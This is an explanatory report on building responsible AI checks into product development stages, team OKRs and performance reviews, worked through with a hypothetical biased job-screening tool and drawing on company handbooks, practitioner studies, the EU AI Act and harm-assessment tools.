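# Building Responsible AI into Product Development, Team Objectives and Performance Reviews

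## Background: how products, team goals and employee reviews work

Responsible AI is work meant to make AI products fair, safe, private, transparent and accountable. It includes technical work, such as testing whether a model makes more errors for one group of people than for another, and procedural work, such as deciding who may stop a release. To make it part of ordinary work, companies that build AI products place checks early in a product's development, write fairness and safety into teams' measured objectives, and add criteria for it to the reviews that determine employees' pay and promotion. All three practices build on processes that technology companies already had for other purposes.

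A hypothetical company sells employers a tool that scores job applications against the job description and sends the highest scorers to a recruiter. The company trained the tool on employers' past hiring decisions. If those employers tended to pass over women who had taken a few years out to raise children, the tool can learn to do the same, thousands of times a day. The rejected applicants would not know why they were turned down, and the recruiter would notice little because she sees only the applications that got through.

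### From idea to launch

The product development lifecycle is the series of stages a product passes through, from idea and design to building, testing, launch and monitoring. GitLab, a company that makes tools for programmers, describes its version in the *Product Development Flow*, part of its public handbook. Work starts on a "validation" track. A product manager, the person who decides what the team builds and why, first confirms that customers have the problem the team wants to solve. Designers then explore several solutions and narrow them down, and the team tests the remaining ones with users. On the "build" track that follows, engineers divide the feature into pieces small enough for one release cycle, write and test the code, launch it, and watch how customers use it. GitLab lets teams overlap these phases or skip any that wouldn't make them more confident, so a well-understood bug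 goes almost straight to the engineers.

This process already includes some checks for harm. The person responsible for a feature consults a legal risk checklist during design and again during planning. Security engineers examine the code during code review, but GitLab classes their check as "non-blocking", so the work isn't held up just because that check is unfinished. The feature's team must also complete a readiness assessment before its general release.

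GitLab's *AI Section Product Development Flow* sets out a faster routine for AI features. The product manager is responsible for the problem and the definition of success, an engineering manager for the delivery date, and a designer for the experience. Nothing reaches customers until the product manager and the designer have approved its quality. When a decision would be hard to undo, the person in charge opens a review window of 48 hours for lower risks, or three days for anything involving law, compliance or many users. After three days, that person ships the feature with a sign-off record of any unresolved objections, which do not automatically stop the release.

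Responsible AI checks would enter the screening tool's development mainly at two points. During design, the team would write an impact assessment, an analysis made before or during development of whom a system could harm and how. The team could ask about career gaps then, while the training data is still easy to change. Just before release, the tool would reach a launch gate, a point at which a product may not proceed until it meets stated conditions or someone with the authority approves an exception. One condition might be a completed test of how the tool ranks applicants of different ages and sexes. A natural measure of these checks is the pre-launch catch rate, the share of all known concerns about a product that the company found before launch. If the company eventually learns of ten problems with the tool and found six of them before launch, the rate is 60 percent.

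### Team goals and tracked numbers

A key performance indicator, or KPI, is a number a company tracks continuously to judge a team or product. For the screening tool, it might be the number of employers who use it each month. GitLab expects a new feature to improve at least one KPI. If the feature doesn't, GitLab tells the team to abandon it and start again from the problem. Its AI teams look at adoption, retention, reliability, and how soon a customer gets a successful result. A tool that ranked mothers too low could do well on all four, because its customers are employers, who would have no complaint.

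An OKR (objective and key results) is a team goal for a set period, with a few measurable results that show whether the team met it. Andy Grove used the method at Intel, and the investor John Doerr later introduced it to Google. According to Google's *Set goals with OKRs*, the company sets OKRs each year and each quarter, usually three to five objectives with about three key results each, and shares them with all its staff. Teams write their own OKRs to support the company's. At the end of the period, the owner grades each key result from 0.0 to 1.0 (launching three of six promised features scores 0.5) and takes a rough average.

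Suppose the screening team wants its tool to become the first choice of employers who hire in volume. It promises to sign 40 new employers and signs 24, for a score of 0.6. It promises to cut the average wait for a recruiter's decision from six days to two and cuts it to four, for a score of 0.5. It promises to launch a Spanish version and does, for a score of 1.0. The average is 0.7, which Google would consider a good quarter because it aims for 0.6 to 0.7 and believes a team with perfect scores has set its goals too low.

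This works for growth and rather badly for safety. If the same team sets out to test the ranking on ten groups of applicants and scores 0.7, it has left three groups untested. Google's internal guidance, excerpted in What Matters' *Google's OKR Playbook*, addresses this by separating aspirational OKRs, where 0.7 is the expected average, from committed ones. A team must deliver a committed OKR in full, changing staffing and schedules to do so. If it expects to fall short, it must tell its managers promptly, and a miss calls for a written postmortem. According to the guidance, teams may not take a commitment seriously if they label it an aspiration.

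A fairness goal for the screening tool would therefore normally be a commitment. The team might pair it with a guardrail metric, a number that must stay within a limit while a team pursues its main goal. For example, the team could sign up as many employers as it liked, as long as the gap between the percentage of men and the percentage of women the tool passes to recruiters stayed below an agreed figure.

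### Reviews, calibration and promotion

A performance review is a periodic rating of an employee that informs decisions on pay and promotion. Google formally separates OKRs from performance reviews. The company does not consider OKRs a comprehensive measure of a person, though they can summarize what someone has worked on and contributed.

GitLab's *Talent Assessment* describes a 2026 review cycle that follows the usual sequence. In January, employees could write an assessment of their own year. Their managers then rated them on performance and growth potential, and nominated some for promotion. In February, managers held calibration meetings to compare and adjust employees' ratings. The annual pay review followed in March, and raises and promotions took effect on May 1. Job duties and role-specific skills make up 60 percent of the performance rating, and competencies GitLab expects of all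 employees make up the other 40. The company expects about 10 percent of staff to be in the lowest of three performance bands, 60 to 65 percent in the middle and 25 percent at the top, but treats these figures as a benchmark rather than a quota.

Calibration exists because some managers rate more strictly than others and each knows mainly their own team. In the meeting, managers from other teams can question a rating or add what they have seen. Managers do not discuss every employee. GitLab requires live discussion only of people rated highest on both scales or lowest on both, and lets those in charge decide whether to discuss anyone else. Each manager brings notes on two or three of an employee's strengths and as many weaknesses, with examples, and anything a manager cannot put into these notes hardly counts.

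Review results can substantially change an employee's bonus. Angelo (2026), in *Meta is changing its performance review to reward output over effort*, described a system under which Meta rates its staff twice a year and pays a bonus each time. Meta expects to place about 20 percent of employees in the top category, which pays 200 percent of the base bonus, and about 70 percent in the next, which pays 115 percent. Around 7 percent would get at most half the base bonus, and 3 percent would get nothing. A few exceptional performers can get up to 300 percent.

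An engineer on the screening tool might spend six weeks finding out why it marks down career gaps, and delay the launch by doing so. In calibration, her manager would then have to present a missed date and an achievement that fits none of her listed duties. If the company had included responsible AI work in those duties, or in the competencies, the other managers would have to weigh it against the missed date.

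### Why published principles left daily work unchanged

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites one count of 84 published sets of responsible AI principles. These mostly agree at a high level, but the researchers judged that it was still very unclear how a team should put them into practice.

Organizational theorists call what tends to happen next decoupling, a gap between an organization's stated policy and its daily practice, or between its practice and the results. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) explains it with the example of a school. A principal can announce a teaching reform, but the principal is not in the classroom, and teachers may carry on as before. Even if they adopt the reform, the school can play down the measures that would show whether pupils learn more than before. The maker of the screening tool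 could fail in either way. It might promise fair hiring while nobody tests the ranking. Or its engineers might run a fairness test before every release, but on sample applications that contain no career gaps, and report no problems each time. Ali and colleagues thought AI ethics especially prone to a gap between practice and results because the results are so hard to measure.

The researchers interviewed 25 people, most of whom did or had done responsible AI work at technology companies. Interviewees described colleagues on product teams as mostly agreeable but focused on launching products. Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training the model, when a serious objection meant a scramble or a missed deadline. Interviewees who had been involved from the idea stage reported much better experiences. One director outside the field said he had never needed his company's fairness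 team because the company reviewed its launches and had launch metrics. Academics had publicly criticized that company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

Metrics mattered as much as deadlines to product teams, which worked toward a "North Star" metric, the one figure that a company puts above the others, often revenue or monthly users. One interviewee said that however much people want to do well, "quarterly goals will get in the way." Companies tended to judge individuals by their contribution to the same figures, so an employee who delayed a launch over an ethical concern risked losing a promotion. Reorganizations were also frequent (an intern on one ethics team had three bosses in three months), and they disrupted the personal relationships that ethics staff without formal authority relied on.

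*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), a policy brief on the same interviews, concluded that relatively few of the companies with published principles had changed their operations significantly. Twenty-five interviews cannot support a claim about an entire industry, particularly when most interviewees had a professional stake in the answer and many other people declined to talk. But they describe a plausible mechanism, in which the principles were not tied to anything that set deadlines, targets or salaries.

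### What 161 studies of practitioners found

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026) provides much broader evidence. It reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in industry, dating from 2019 to August 2025. Most of the studies are based on interviews.

In the studies up to 2022, responsible AI was largely the work of volunteers. Many practitioners had never run a fairness test. Those who had sometimes found a bias by chance or started a test after an informal chat, and some had instructions to respond to public scandals rather than look for problems. From 2023 on, researchers describe something more like a profession. Companies employ AI ethics specialists and responsible AI engineers, run dedicated pipelines for fairness testing, and set up steering committees. Some have made voluntary guidelines into mandatory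 checklists or set risk thresholds that a tool must meet before deployment, and a few practitioners have documentation among their KPIs.

Part of this shift may reflect whom the researchers interviewed, since the early and late studies used different samples, and a company with a fairness team can supply interviewees from that team. Vaast's study, one of those under review, is less affected by this problem because she returned in 2023 to the same 26 practitioners she had interviewed in 2020. They too saw a broad move toward treating AI ethics as important, but this is evidence about attitudes, which were never the main obstacle.

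Priority remains a problem. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies rank responsible AI below other AI development. Deng and colleagues do not break this figure down by year, but only 54 of the papers appeared before 2023. Even if all 54 report the problem, more than 60 of the 107 later papers must report it too, which is well over half. Practitioners in these studies say that their teams are understaffed, that product groups set their schedules and budgets, and that leaders push back whenever the work would delay a launch. Short of time, they check systems for bias only superficially. Some fear that their own procedures are turning into box-ticking, and Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", a form of decoupling in which a company adopts committees and paperwork that do not change its decisions.

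The studies lean heavily toward Western participants. By one count in the review, 130 of the 161 studies included participants from the United States, 62 from the United Kingdom or elsewhere in Europe, and 9 from Asia. Elsewhere the review gives the American share as 38 percent without explaining the difference, but the Western tilt remains. Most of the studies concern predictive models, such as those that might score a job application, and hardly any look inside laboratories such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

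Startups report more difficulty than large companies in finding support for this work. In a 2021 study, people at small firms recognized that they should assess their models for bias, but they had little capacity to do so because their firm's survival was in question and they had no dedicated team to turn to.

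## Placing fairness and safety checks in the development schedule

In its first few weeks, even a startup with no responsible AI team makes most of the choices that determine whom its product will treat badly. It chooses what the model will predict and which records to train it on. These choices become harder to change at each later stage, so fairness and safety checks are most useful early, while the team can still act on the results.

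### The checks, stage by stage

| Stage | Check | Who does it | What it produces | What the team can still change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem choice | Whom could this harm, and should we build it? | Product manager, designer, someone who knows the field | Impact assessment, with a list of groups to test | Everything, including the decision to build |
| Data | Where do the records come from, whom do they leave out, and what do the labels measure? | Data scientists, with the people who label the data | Written description of the data and its gaps | Sources, labels, the thing the model predicts |
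| Model | Do errors and selection rates differ between the listed groups? | Data scientists and machine learning engineers | Test results for each group | Inputs and training method; the data too, at the price of retraining |
| Integration | What do users do with the output? | User researchers and engineers | Findings from trials of the whole product | Cut-offs, default settings, screens, human review |
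| Launch | Do the results meet the agreed conditions? | Product manager and whoever can approve an exception | Launch decision, with any exceptions on record | Date, customers, permitted uses |
| Monitoring | Do results in real use match the tests? | Data scientists and customer support | Incident log and regular reports | Settings at once, the model in its next version, past decisions hardly ever |

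For the job-screening tool, the problem stage matters most. The team plans to predict whom employers would hire, which is easy to confuse with who would do the job well. It could instead predict an employee's performance after a year, although those records exist only for people who got the job. Or it could limit the tool to checking whether an applicant holds the required licenses. The team should also add parents returning to work to the list of groups at this stage, because otherwise the later tests probably won't cover them.

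At the data stage, a data scientist would compare how often past employers hired people with career gaps and similar applicants without them. If the company pays people to label applications as strong or weak, those labelers may see a problem before anyone else, but Deng and colleagues found that labelers seldom have a way to report one. Many work through outside vendors under tight deadlines, with no direct contact with the team that wrote their instructions.

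Model testing is the most familiar check, but it is easy to get wrong. In a 2022 study covered by the same review, practitioners tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded a person's sex. That would do little for the screening tool, because a career gap carries much of the same information. Comparing the overall pass rates of men and women might not reveal the fault either. Suppose the tool passes 20 percent of 1,000 men and 18.6 percent of 1,000 women, a difference that looks tolerable. It could still be passing 176 of the 800 women without a career gap (22 percent) and only 10 of the 200 women with one (5 percent).

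At integration, the model's scores become part of how recruiters work. One employer might interview the top 30 percent of applicants and another the top 5 percent, and a bias that is barely visible at the first cut-off can be severe at the second. At this stage the team can still change the range of cut-offs it offers, or show recruiters a random sample of the applications the tool rejected. By launch, its main options are to delay, restrict the product to certain customers or accept the risk. A later section covers who may make that decision. After launch, employers will report crashes and slow pages because they are paying customers, but applicants have no account with the company. The company therefore has to give applicants a way to complain, and it has to track pass rates by group itself.

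### Do late fixes cost many times more?

Software engineers often justify early checks by claiming that mistakes take far more effort to fix later. One widely copied chart shows the effort of fixing a mistake in the requirements rising 40-fold by the time users test the software, and another shows a 100-fold increase for large projects. Both increases occur before delivery. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced the evidence for this effect. Nearly every citation led back to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* or related works, and the book's data came from large systems of the 1970s. A later report on NASA projects listed nine sources for the effect as "studies", but only Boehm's had real project data, and four used fictitious examples.

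The researchers then analyzed 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014 whose developers had logged their work by the minute. A typical design mistake took 11 minutes to fix if the team found it in the design review and 13 if they found it in system testing, near the end. The only statistically significant increase was threefold, far below a hundredfold. Mistakes from the planning stage took 8 minutes to fix at the first review and 24 when the developers tested individual pieces of code.

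This is good evidence against a universal law that defects become harder to fix with delay, but weaker evidence that delay does no harm. Mistakes in the requirements took 13 minutes to fix at the first review and 24 to 33 minutes in the last rounds of testing, but fix times varied so much that the difference could have been due to chance. The projects were small, with a median of six people and 61 days. All of them used one development method, which the employer of two of the four researchers created and promotes. The data stop at delivery and don't account for how serious a defect was. For large projects, people from Toshiba and IBM had earlier reported ratios of 137 to 1 and 117 to 1 for fixing defects found after delivery compared with those found early, but they did not publish the data.

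Some of this should carry over to AI products. A confusing label on the recruiter's screen or a badly chosen default cut-off is an ordinary software defect, and fixing it a week before launch may cost about as much as fixing it earlier. The choice of training data or prediction target is more like a choice of architecture, and Menzies and colleagues allow that bad early decisions about a system's basic architecture may be too expensive to reverse. If the screening team changes its target, it must gather new records, retrain the model and repeat every test. The data from the 171 projects don't include a figure for the cost of such a change.

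These estimates also count only developers' time. If the tool runs for three months before anyone notices the fault, even a ten-minute repair does nothing for the applicants the tool has already turned away. That harm, and the options a team loses as the schedule advances, are better arguments for early checks than the hundredfold figure.

### Sorting projects at intake

No company can give every project a long review at the idea stage, and most projects don't need one. Intake triage is a short set of questions, asked when a project starts, that sends it to a light or a full review. A workable set might be:

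- Will the output affect whether someone gets a job, a loan, a home, an education, medical care or a public benefit?
- Could a wrong output injure someone, physically or psychologically?
- Does the system use or infer sensitive facts, such as health or ethnicity?
- Can the people it affects notice a mistake and contest it?
- Does a person look at every result, including the rejections?
- Is this a new use, or a small change to something the company has already reviewed?

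A "yes" to any of the first three questions should trigger a full review. The screening tool qualifies on the first question alone, and a "no" to both the fourth and fifth adds to the concern. A feature that corrects spelling in job advertisements would get a light review, perhaps a one-page form and a standard test.

Sorting a risky project into the light group is the more dangerous mistake, because the team skips the work that would have found the problem and then believes it has clearance. Sending harmless projects to full review does less visible harm by taking reviewers' time away from risky ones. If cautious rules raise the number of projects from 30 to 60, reviewers with 1,200 hours a year can give each one 20 hours instead of 40. The screening tool might then get half the review time because the spelling feature was reviewed too. Teams that wait weeks for approval of something harmless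 also learn to make their next project sound less risky.

The people who answer the questions usually want the project to go ahead, so they already have a motive to get around the checks. Viganò, Hauser and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Implementation*, interviewed 11 people who worked on responsible AI in Switzerland or advised companies there. One said a business manager who strongly wanted to see a project through might "consider ways to circumvent such checks."

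A company can check how often its triage wrongly assigns a light review by fully reviewing a few of those projects, chosen at random. Ten projects is a small sample, but if two of them needed the full review, that is still a sign that the triage questions let too much through. The company should also repeat the triage when a product's purpose changes. The screening tool, for example, may have begun by flagging incomplete applications, which deserved a light review, and gained its ranking feature a year later.

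### A separate review or more questions on the privacy form

Someone has to make teams answer these questions, but a new mandatory form is hard to get approved. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (2023), an earlier study that Deng led, describes a workaround that the researchers call "piggybacking".

The 2023 study drew on interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners. One data scientist had written a checklist for racial bias, which the company rejected several times. However, the company already required every product team to complete a ten-question privacy impact assessment before launching an AI feature. The data scientist made allies on the privacy team and added fairness questions to their form. Nobody had to persuade product teams to fill it out, and people from other teams began asking how they could work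 on fairness too.

Teams can also build fairness checks into meetings they already hold. One product manager turned some of the team's regular all-hands meetings into "co-evaluation meetings", where engineers and product staff reviewed the model's false positives and false negatives together. For each step in building the model, the product staff supplied a fairness requirement and the engineers supplied a guideline for implementing it.

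Piggybacking has drawbacks because the added questions depend on the existing review's timing, reviewers and powers. A form that is due before launch can arrive long after the team has trained its model. A privacy specialist may not know whether a gap in selection rates is alarming. If the existing review doesn't hold up the work, as with GitLab's security check, the fairness check won't either. The data scientist doubted that the arrangement would last and wanted leaders to fund fairness work directly. All the participants who described piggybacking on privacy procedures worked at companies with at least 25,000 employees, so a startup without an established privacy review may have nothing to attach the questions to.

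The two reviews can also conflict. Privacy reviewers usually want a company to collect less personal data, but testing for ethnic bias requires knowing or estimating applicants' ethnicity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act, eases this conflict. Makers of high-risk systems could already process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The amendment extends that permission to companies that use such systems, and to makers and users of other AI systems, where the processing is strictly necessary.

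A separate review lets specialists choose the questions and ask them at the idea stage, but it needs its own staff and a leader willing to defend it when a launch slips. It combines fairly well with the privacy form. The form can include the triage questions, as long as teams answer them at the start of a project, and a separate group can handle the few projects that need a full review.

### What European law requires

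The AI Act classes most recruitment software as high-risk, so the screening tool's maker will have to meet two requirements that directly affect its schedule. Article 9 requires risk management to be a "continuous iterative process" throughout the system's lifecycle, in the wording reproduced by activemind.legal's *Article 9*. The company must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate their seriousness and adopt measures against them. It must also test the system against predefined metrics and thresholds before putting it on the market. The European Commission's *Article 9* describes a process that the company regularly reviews and updates, so a single assessment at the launch gate would not be enough.

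Article 17 requires a written quality management system. It must include procedures for controlling the design, managing data, testing before, during and after development, and monitoring the product once it is in use. It must also set out which managers and staff are responsible for what. Small companies without partner or linked enterprises may meet some of these requirements in a simplified way, and the Commission must issue guidelines on this.

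Both articles were due to apply to high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but the amending regulation, dated July 8 of that year, postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists employment among the uses for which the rules now start on December 2, 2027. For AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is August 2, 2028.

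Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. European standards bodies write these harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in development. The Commission's template for monitoring plans is due on September 2, 2027, which would leave the screening company three months to use it.

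Under the Act, a high-risk system already on sale before the deadline generally has to meet these requirements only if its maker later changes the design significantly. A company could therefore gain by launching early and leaving a flawed design alone, even though the law is meant to encourage continuous improvement.

### Voluntary standards and Microsoft's example

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for how an organization manages its AI work. The organization must assess risks and the effects of its systems on people and society, assign responsibilities, and audit itself. An outside auditor can certify the management system, but the certificate doesn't cover individual products, so a certified company could still sell a screening tool that gives mothers lower scores. Certification also doesn't provide the AI Act's presumption of compliance, which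 only harmonised standards can give.

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, is voluntary and offers no certification. It divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities. "Map" establishes the system's purpose and whom it could affect, and should give the team enough information to decide early whether to proceed. "Measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers deciding which risks to treat and how. Each organization sets its own acceptable level of risk. Deng and colleagues cite two recent studies in which practitioners were adapting such frameworks to their own processes.

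Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard is more specific about timing. Its second version, published in June 2022, turns six principles into 17 goals with required steps for each. A team completes an impact assessment early, typically while defining the product's vision and requirements, and gets its reviewers' approval before development starts. The team updates the assessment at least once a year, when it adds an intended use, and before moving to a new release stage. The screening tool's team would therefore update its assessment when the tool changed from flagging incomplete applications to ranking people.

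The standard also requires teams to report any "sensitive use" to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI for further review. Sensitive uses include systems that could cause physical or psychological injury, threaten human rights, or affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a tool that screens job applicants could.

One fairness goal in Microsoft's standard applies to systems that help allocate opportunities in areas such as employment, finance and housing. It requires the team to identify the groups at risk, evaluate its data and system for those groups, and reconsider the training data, inputs, objective and training method if it finds gaps. Those remedies belong to the first three rows of the table above, so a team that first ran the evaluation in launch week would have little chance of using them. The standard doesn't set a maximum gap between groups. Because it is a rulebook,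 it also provides little evidence of how often Microsoft's teams follow it under deadline pressure.

### Earlier than before, but often still late

Teams appear to start work on fairness sooner than they once did. In their review, Deng and colleagues compare an earlier study, which found that teams often neglected fairness when formulating the problem, with five studies from 2024 and 2025. In the later studies, many teams looked for bias in their training data and considered the effects on marginalized groups at that stage. The samples differ, and practitioners were describing their own work, as in the review's other comparisons over time. Five of the review's nine authors are at Microsoft Research, so they have unusual knowledge of the industry but are also part of it.

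Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) reported less encouraging results in *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*. They interviewed seven practitioners, surveyed 51, and concluded that ethical decision-making had not become a working part of the development lifecycle. They recruited through their own contacts and online forums, and about half of the survey respondents worked in software development rather than AI. Both findings could easily be true, since specialist teams may be starting earlier while much of the industry has yet to start.

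Part of the delay comes from the tools. Most fairness toolkits evaluate a model's predictions, so a team that relies on them cannot run any checks until it has a model. Teams get much less help with labeling data or choosing inputs. More than 100 of the 161 papers in Deng and colleagues' review report that guidance is too abstract to apply to real development work. Companies also tend to consult users only after settling the core features, and some leaders are reluctant to show outsiders anything unfinished.

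Lack of budget and clear ownership also causes delays. The Swiss interviewees told Viganò and colleagues that companies often had no dedicated budget for responsible AI and underestimated how long it would take. Responsibility was usually split among legal, IT and digital responsibility teams, with little involvement from top management. With responsibility split this way, departments may miss the first planning meeting because each assumes another will attend.

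A growing number of teams also miss the early stages because another company carried them out. Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, lists this modular way of building AI as one of four common barriers to responsible practice. If the screening company builds on a language model from an outside supplier, it starts at the third row of the table, after someone else has chosen the data. It can test the model and adjust how it uses the scores, but it may never learn what the model was trained on. For high-risk systems, the amended AI Act requires suppliers of such models to agree in writing on what information and technical access they will provide, so that the company selling the finished product can meet its obligations.

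## Assessing possible harms at the design stage

When triage marks a product for full review, as it would with the job-screening tool, the team writes an impact assessment before training a model. The team describes how the product will be used and whom it will affect, then lists and rates the possible harms. For each harm, the team chooses a design change or a test and assigns an owner and a date.

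### The procedure, worked through for the screening tool

The description of the use has to be specific enough for someone to find fault with it, and "AI for smarter hiring" isn't. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) divides a use into its purpose, the technical capability behind it, the domain, the people who run the system and the people it affects. The screening team might write that its tool ranks applications by their match with a job description (capability) so that recruiters have fewer to read (purpose), for hospital jobs that attract hundreds of applicants (domain). Recruiters run the tool, and it affects applicants. Designers meet recruiters far more often than applicants, but applicants would bear most of the harm. The team should also list people affected indirectly, such as patients on a ward that stays short of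 staff because the tool rejected good nurses.

Each harm on the list should name who suffers it and how. The team can look for harms by imagining that the tool fails, that it works but recruiters rely on it carelessly, and that someone deliberately misuses it. If training is due to start on April 20, the result might look like this:

| Who is harmed, and how | Severity | Likelihood | Design change | Test | Owner and date |
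|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents returning to work get low scores because past employers rejected people with career gaps | High | High | Predict whether applicants have the listed skills, instead of whom employers hired | Score 500 pairs of applications that differ only in a two-year gap | Lead data scientist, March 20 |
| Applicants lose credit for a license because the software misreads their file | High | Medium | Show applicants the extracted details and let them make corrections | Compare the software's reading of 200 oddly formatted files with a person's | Engineer for file import, March 27 |
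| Nurses from abroad score low because the records include few people like them | High | Medium | Add a list of equivalent foreign qualifications | Have two nursing managers rank 100 applications without seeing the scores | Product manager, April 3 |
| Good applicants just below the cut-off never get a human reader | Medium | High | Add a random sample of rejected applications to each recruiter's list | Count how many of these the recruiters at three employers would interview | Designer, April 10 |
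| An employer runs its current staff through the tool to decide whom to lay off | High | Low | Accept only applications for an open vacancy, and forbid other uses in the contract | Try to load staff records into the prototype | Company lawyer, April 17 |

In the real document, the last column would contain people's names. The dates are deadlines for the design changes, so they all fall before training starts. Some of the tests need a working model, but the team should write them down now, and define what counts as failure, so that nobody can pick an easier test later. For the career-gap pairs, the team might count an average drop of more than two points out of 100 as a failure. Better training data would help returning parents and nurses from abroad, but it would not address misread files, unread applications or layoffs.

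Even experienced raters can differ widely on how likely or severe a possible harm is. In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) had seven people with responsible AI experience rate 989 possible harms of AI features, with three raters for each harm. Agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. For example, three raters scored the risk of a wrong article summary damaging journalists' reputations 1, 4 and 3 out of 4 for likelihood, and 1, 3 and 4 for severity.

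The screening team should have several people rate each harm separately and write down their reasons. Ideally, at least one of them has returned to work after raising children. The ratings can help the team decide what to work on first, but they are too unreliable to justify dropping a harm from the list. Bogucka and colleagues' template lets a team combine the ratings into an overall risk level, which would look more precise than the ratings it is based on.

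### Comparing the tool with no AI at all

The assessment should also describe how an employer would fill the job without the tool. Suppose a hospital gets 600 applications for a post and a recruiter spends two minutes on each, or 20 hours in total. An ordinary web form could ask applicants whether they hold the required license and can work nights. If 240 answer yes to both, reading their applications takes eight hours. The AI tool therefore saves at most eight hours compared with the form, and in exchange the hospital accepts the risks in the table. The form has problems too, since a nurse from abroad may not know whether her license counts, but she can see the question and ask about it.

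Saving eight hours per vacancy may still be worthwhile, particularly for a hospital that fills 50 posts a month. If the team goes ahead, it should write down what would make it stop, such as a career-gap penalty that it can't get below two points. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a fairness checklist item that few product teams would put in a plan unprompted: if a team cannot mitigate the harms it finds in user testing, it should document why and "consider aborting development."

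### Checklists and the work of adapting them

Many teams have trouble identifying possible harms to rate. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. One practitioner said that "people don't know what to ask." The researchers held 14 interviews and ran two rounds of workshops in which participants annotated a draft, revising it after each round. The checklist covers six stages, from envisioning a product to monitoring it after launch.

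The checklist's items call for discussion rather than a yes or no. In one, the team examines its plans for possible harms to different groups and weighs these against the benefits for each group. Some participants had worried that teams could meet fixed thresholds without making a product fairer, so the researchers included none. A team therefore has to set its own limits, as the screening team did with its two-point limit.

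*AI Fairness Checklist*, by Madaio, Stark and colleagues, warns that considering each group separately may hide harms to people who belong to several groups at once. Women with career gaps, for example, belong to two.

In the 2020 study, researchers asked practitioners what they wanted from a checklist and what worried them about it. Many wanted a formal process so they could raise a concern without becoming, as one put it, "this annoying squeaky wheel." The researchers did not compare teams with and without a checklist, so the study provides no evidence that checklist users find more harms. Aviation gives some reason for caution. Airline pilots sometimes skipped or bundled items that seemed to duplicate other checks, and missed critical actions as a result. After several crashes in the 1980s, researchers concluded that a checklist's success depended heavily on the airline's procedures and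 culture.

In the 2024 study, Madaio and colleagues interviewed 13 practitioners at seven organizations about how they had adapted the fairness checklist or would adapt it. Only four had used any AI fairness or ethics checklist before, so many of the answers are predictions. Participants expected to add items for their own field, such as health privacy law, and remove some that didn't apply. One described doing this at a half-day kickoff meeting.

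Turning checklist items into tasks was harder. One participant loved an item about who gains and who loses power through a system, but expected colleagues to respond, "Well, what do I do about that?" For the screening tool, one answer is to let applicants correct the information the software extracts from their files. But participants often said their teams lacked the time or knowledge to come up with such answers. Most thought the product manager should adapt the checklist, but many were unsure who would decide whether an item was complete.

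The discussions could still be useful later. A data science manager said that when colleagues questioned the use of race or gender in a model, the team could point back to what it had agreed at the start.

### Software that suggests harms

A checklist can remind the screening team to consider who might be hurt, but the team still has to think of the nurse from abroad on its own. Farsight, a tool that Wang and colleagues built at Google, offers suggestions while someone is writing a prompt, the instructions given to a language model. It shows news reports about failures of similar products, and a language model proposes possible uses, the people affected and harms to them. The user can edit or delete these and add others. Before finishing the tool, the researchers spoke with ten Google employees who wrote prompts. None of the six without responsible AI expertise said they usually considered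 harms while writing them.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 42 other Google employees, assigning them to groups at random as far as their schedules allowed. Each participant first had ten minutes to list, without help, harms that an email summarizer might cause. They then spent up to 25 minutes on a system that detects toxic text, using Farsight, a simpler version called Farsight Lite, or a document that combined Microsoft's harm-modeling questions with a published list of harm types. Finally, they had ten minutes to list harms from an article summarizer, again without help.

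People who had used Farsight listed an average of 2.42 more harms in the final task than in the first, and those who had used Farsight Lite listed 3.00 more. Those with the document listed 0.14 fewer. Both increases were statistically significant, even though each group had only 14 people. However, the researchers tested each group's change against zero, not against the change in the document group. They found no significant change in the average likelihood or severity of the harms, but the raters agreed so little that the researchers could easily have missed a real change.

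In another part of the experiment, 28 participants used the document for one product and a version of Farsight for another, and they listed about four more harms with Farsight. This comparison gave Farsight an advantage, because its users could select harms that the language model had written, while users of the document had to think of every harm themselves. The unaided task is therefore better evidence that people learned something.

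Participants also changed how they searched for harms. At first most started from the ways the AI could fail, but afterwards more started from the people who would use it. For the toxic-text detector, Farsight sometimes suggested that a human resources department might use it to screen job applicants, which few participants had expected. One participant then reasoned that the detector would wrongly reject more people from underrepresented groups and so undermine the company's efforts to hire them.

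But Farsight offered no advice on what to do about a harm. One participant said this made them anxious, and another warned that people have an "empathy quota" that such warnings could use up. The procedure above limits this problem by requiring a change or a test for every harm.

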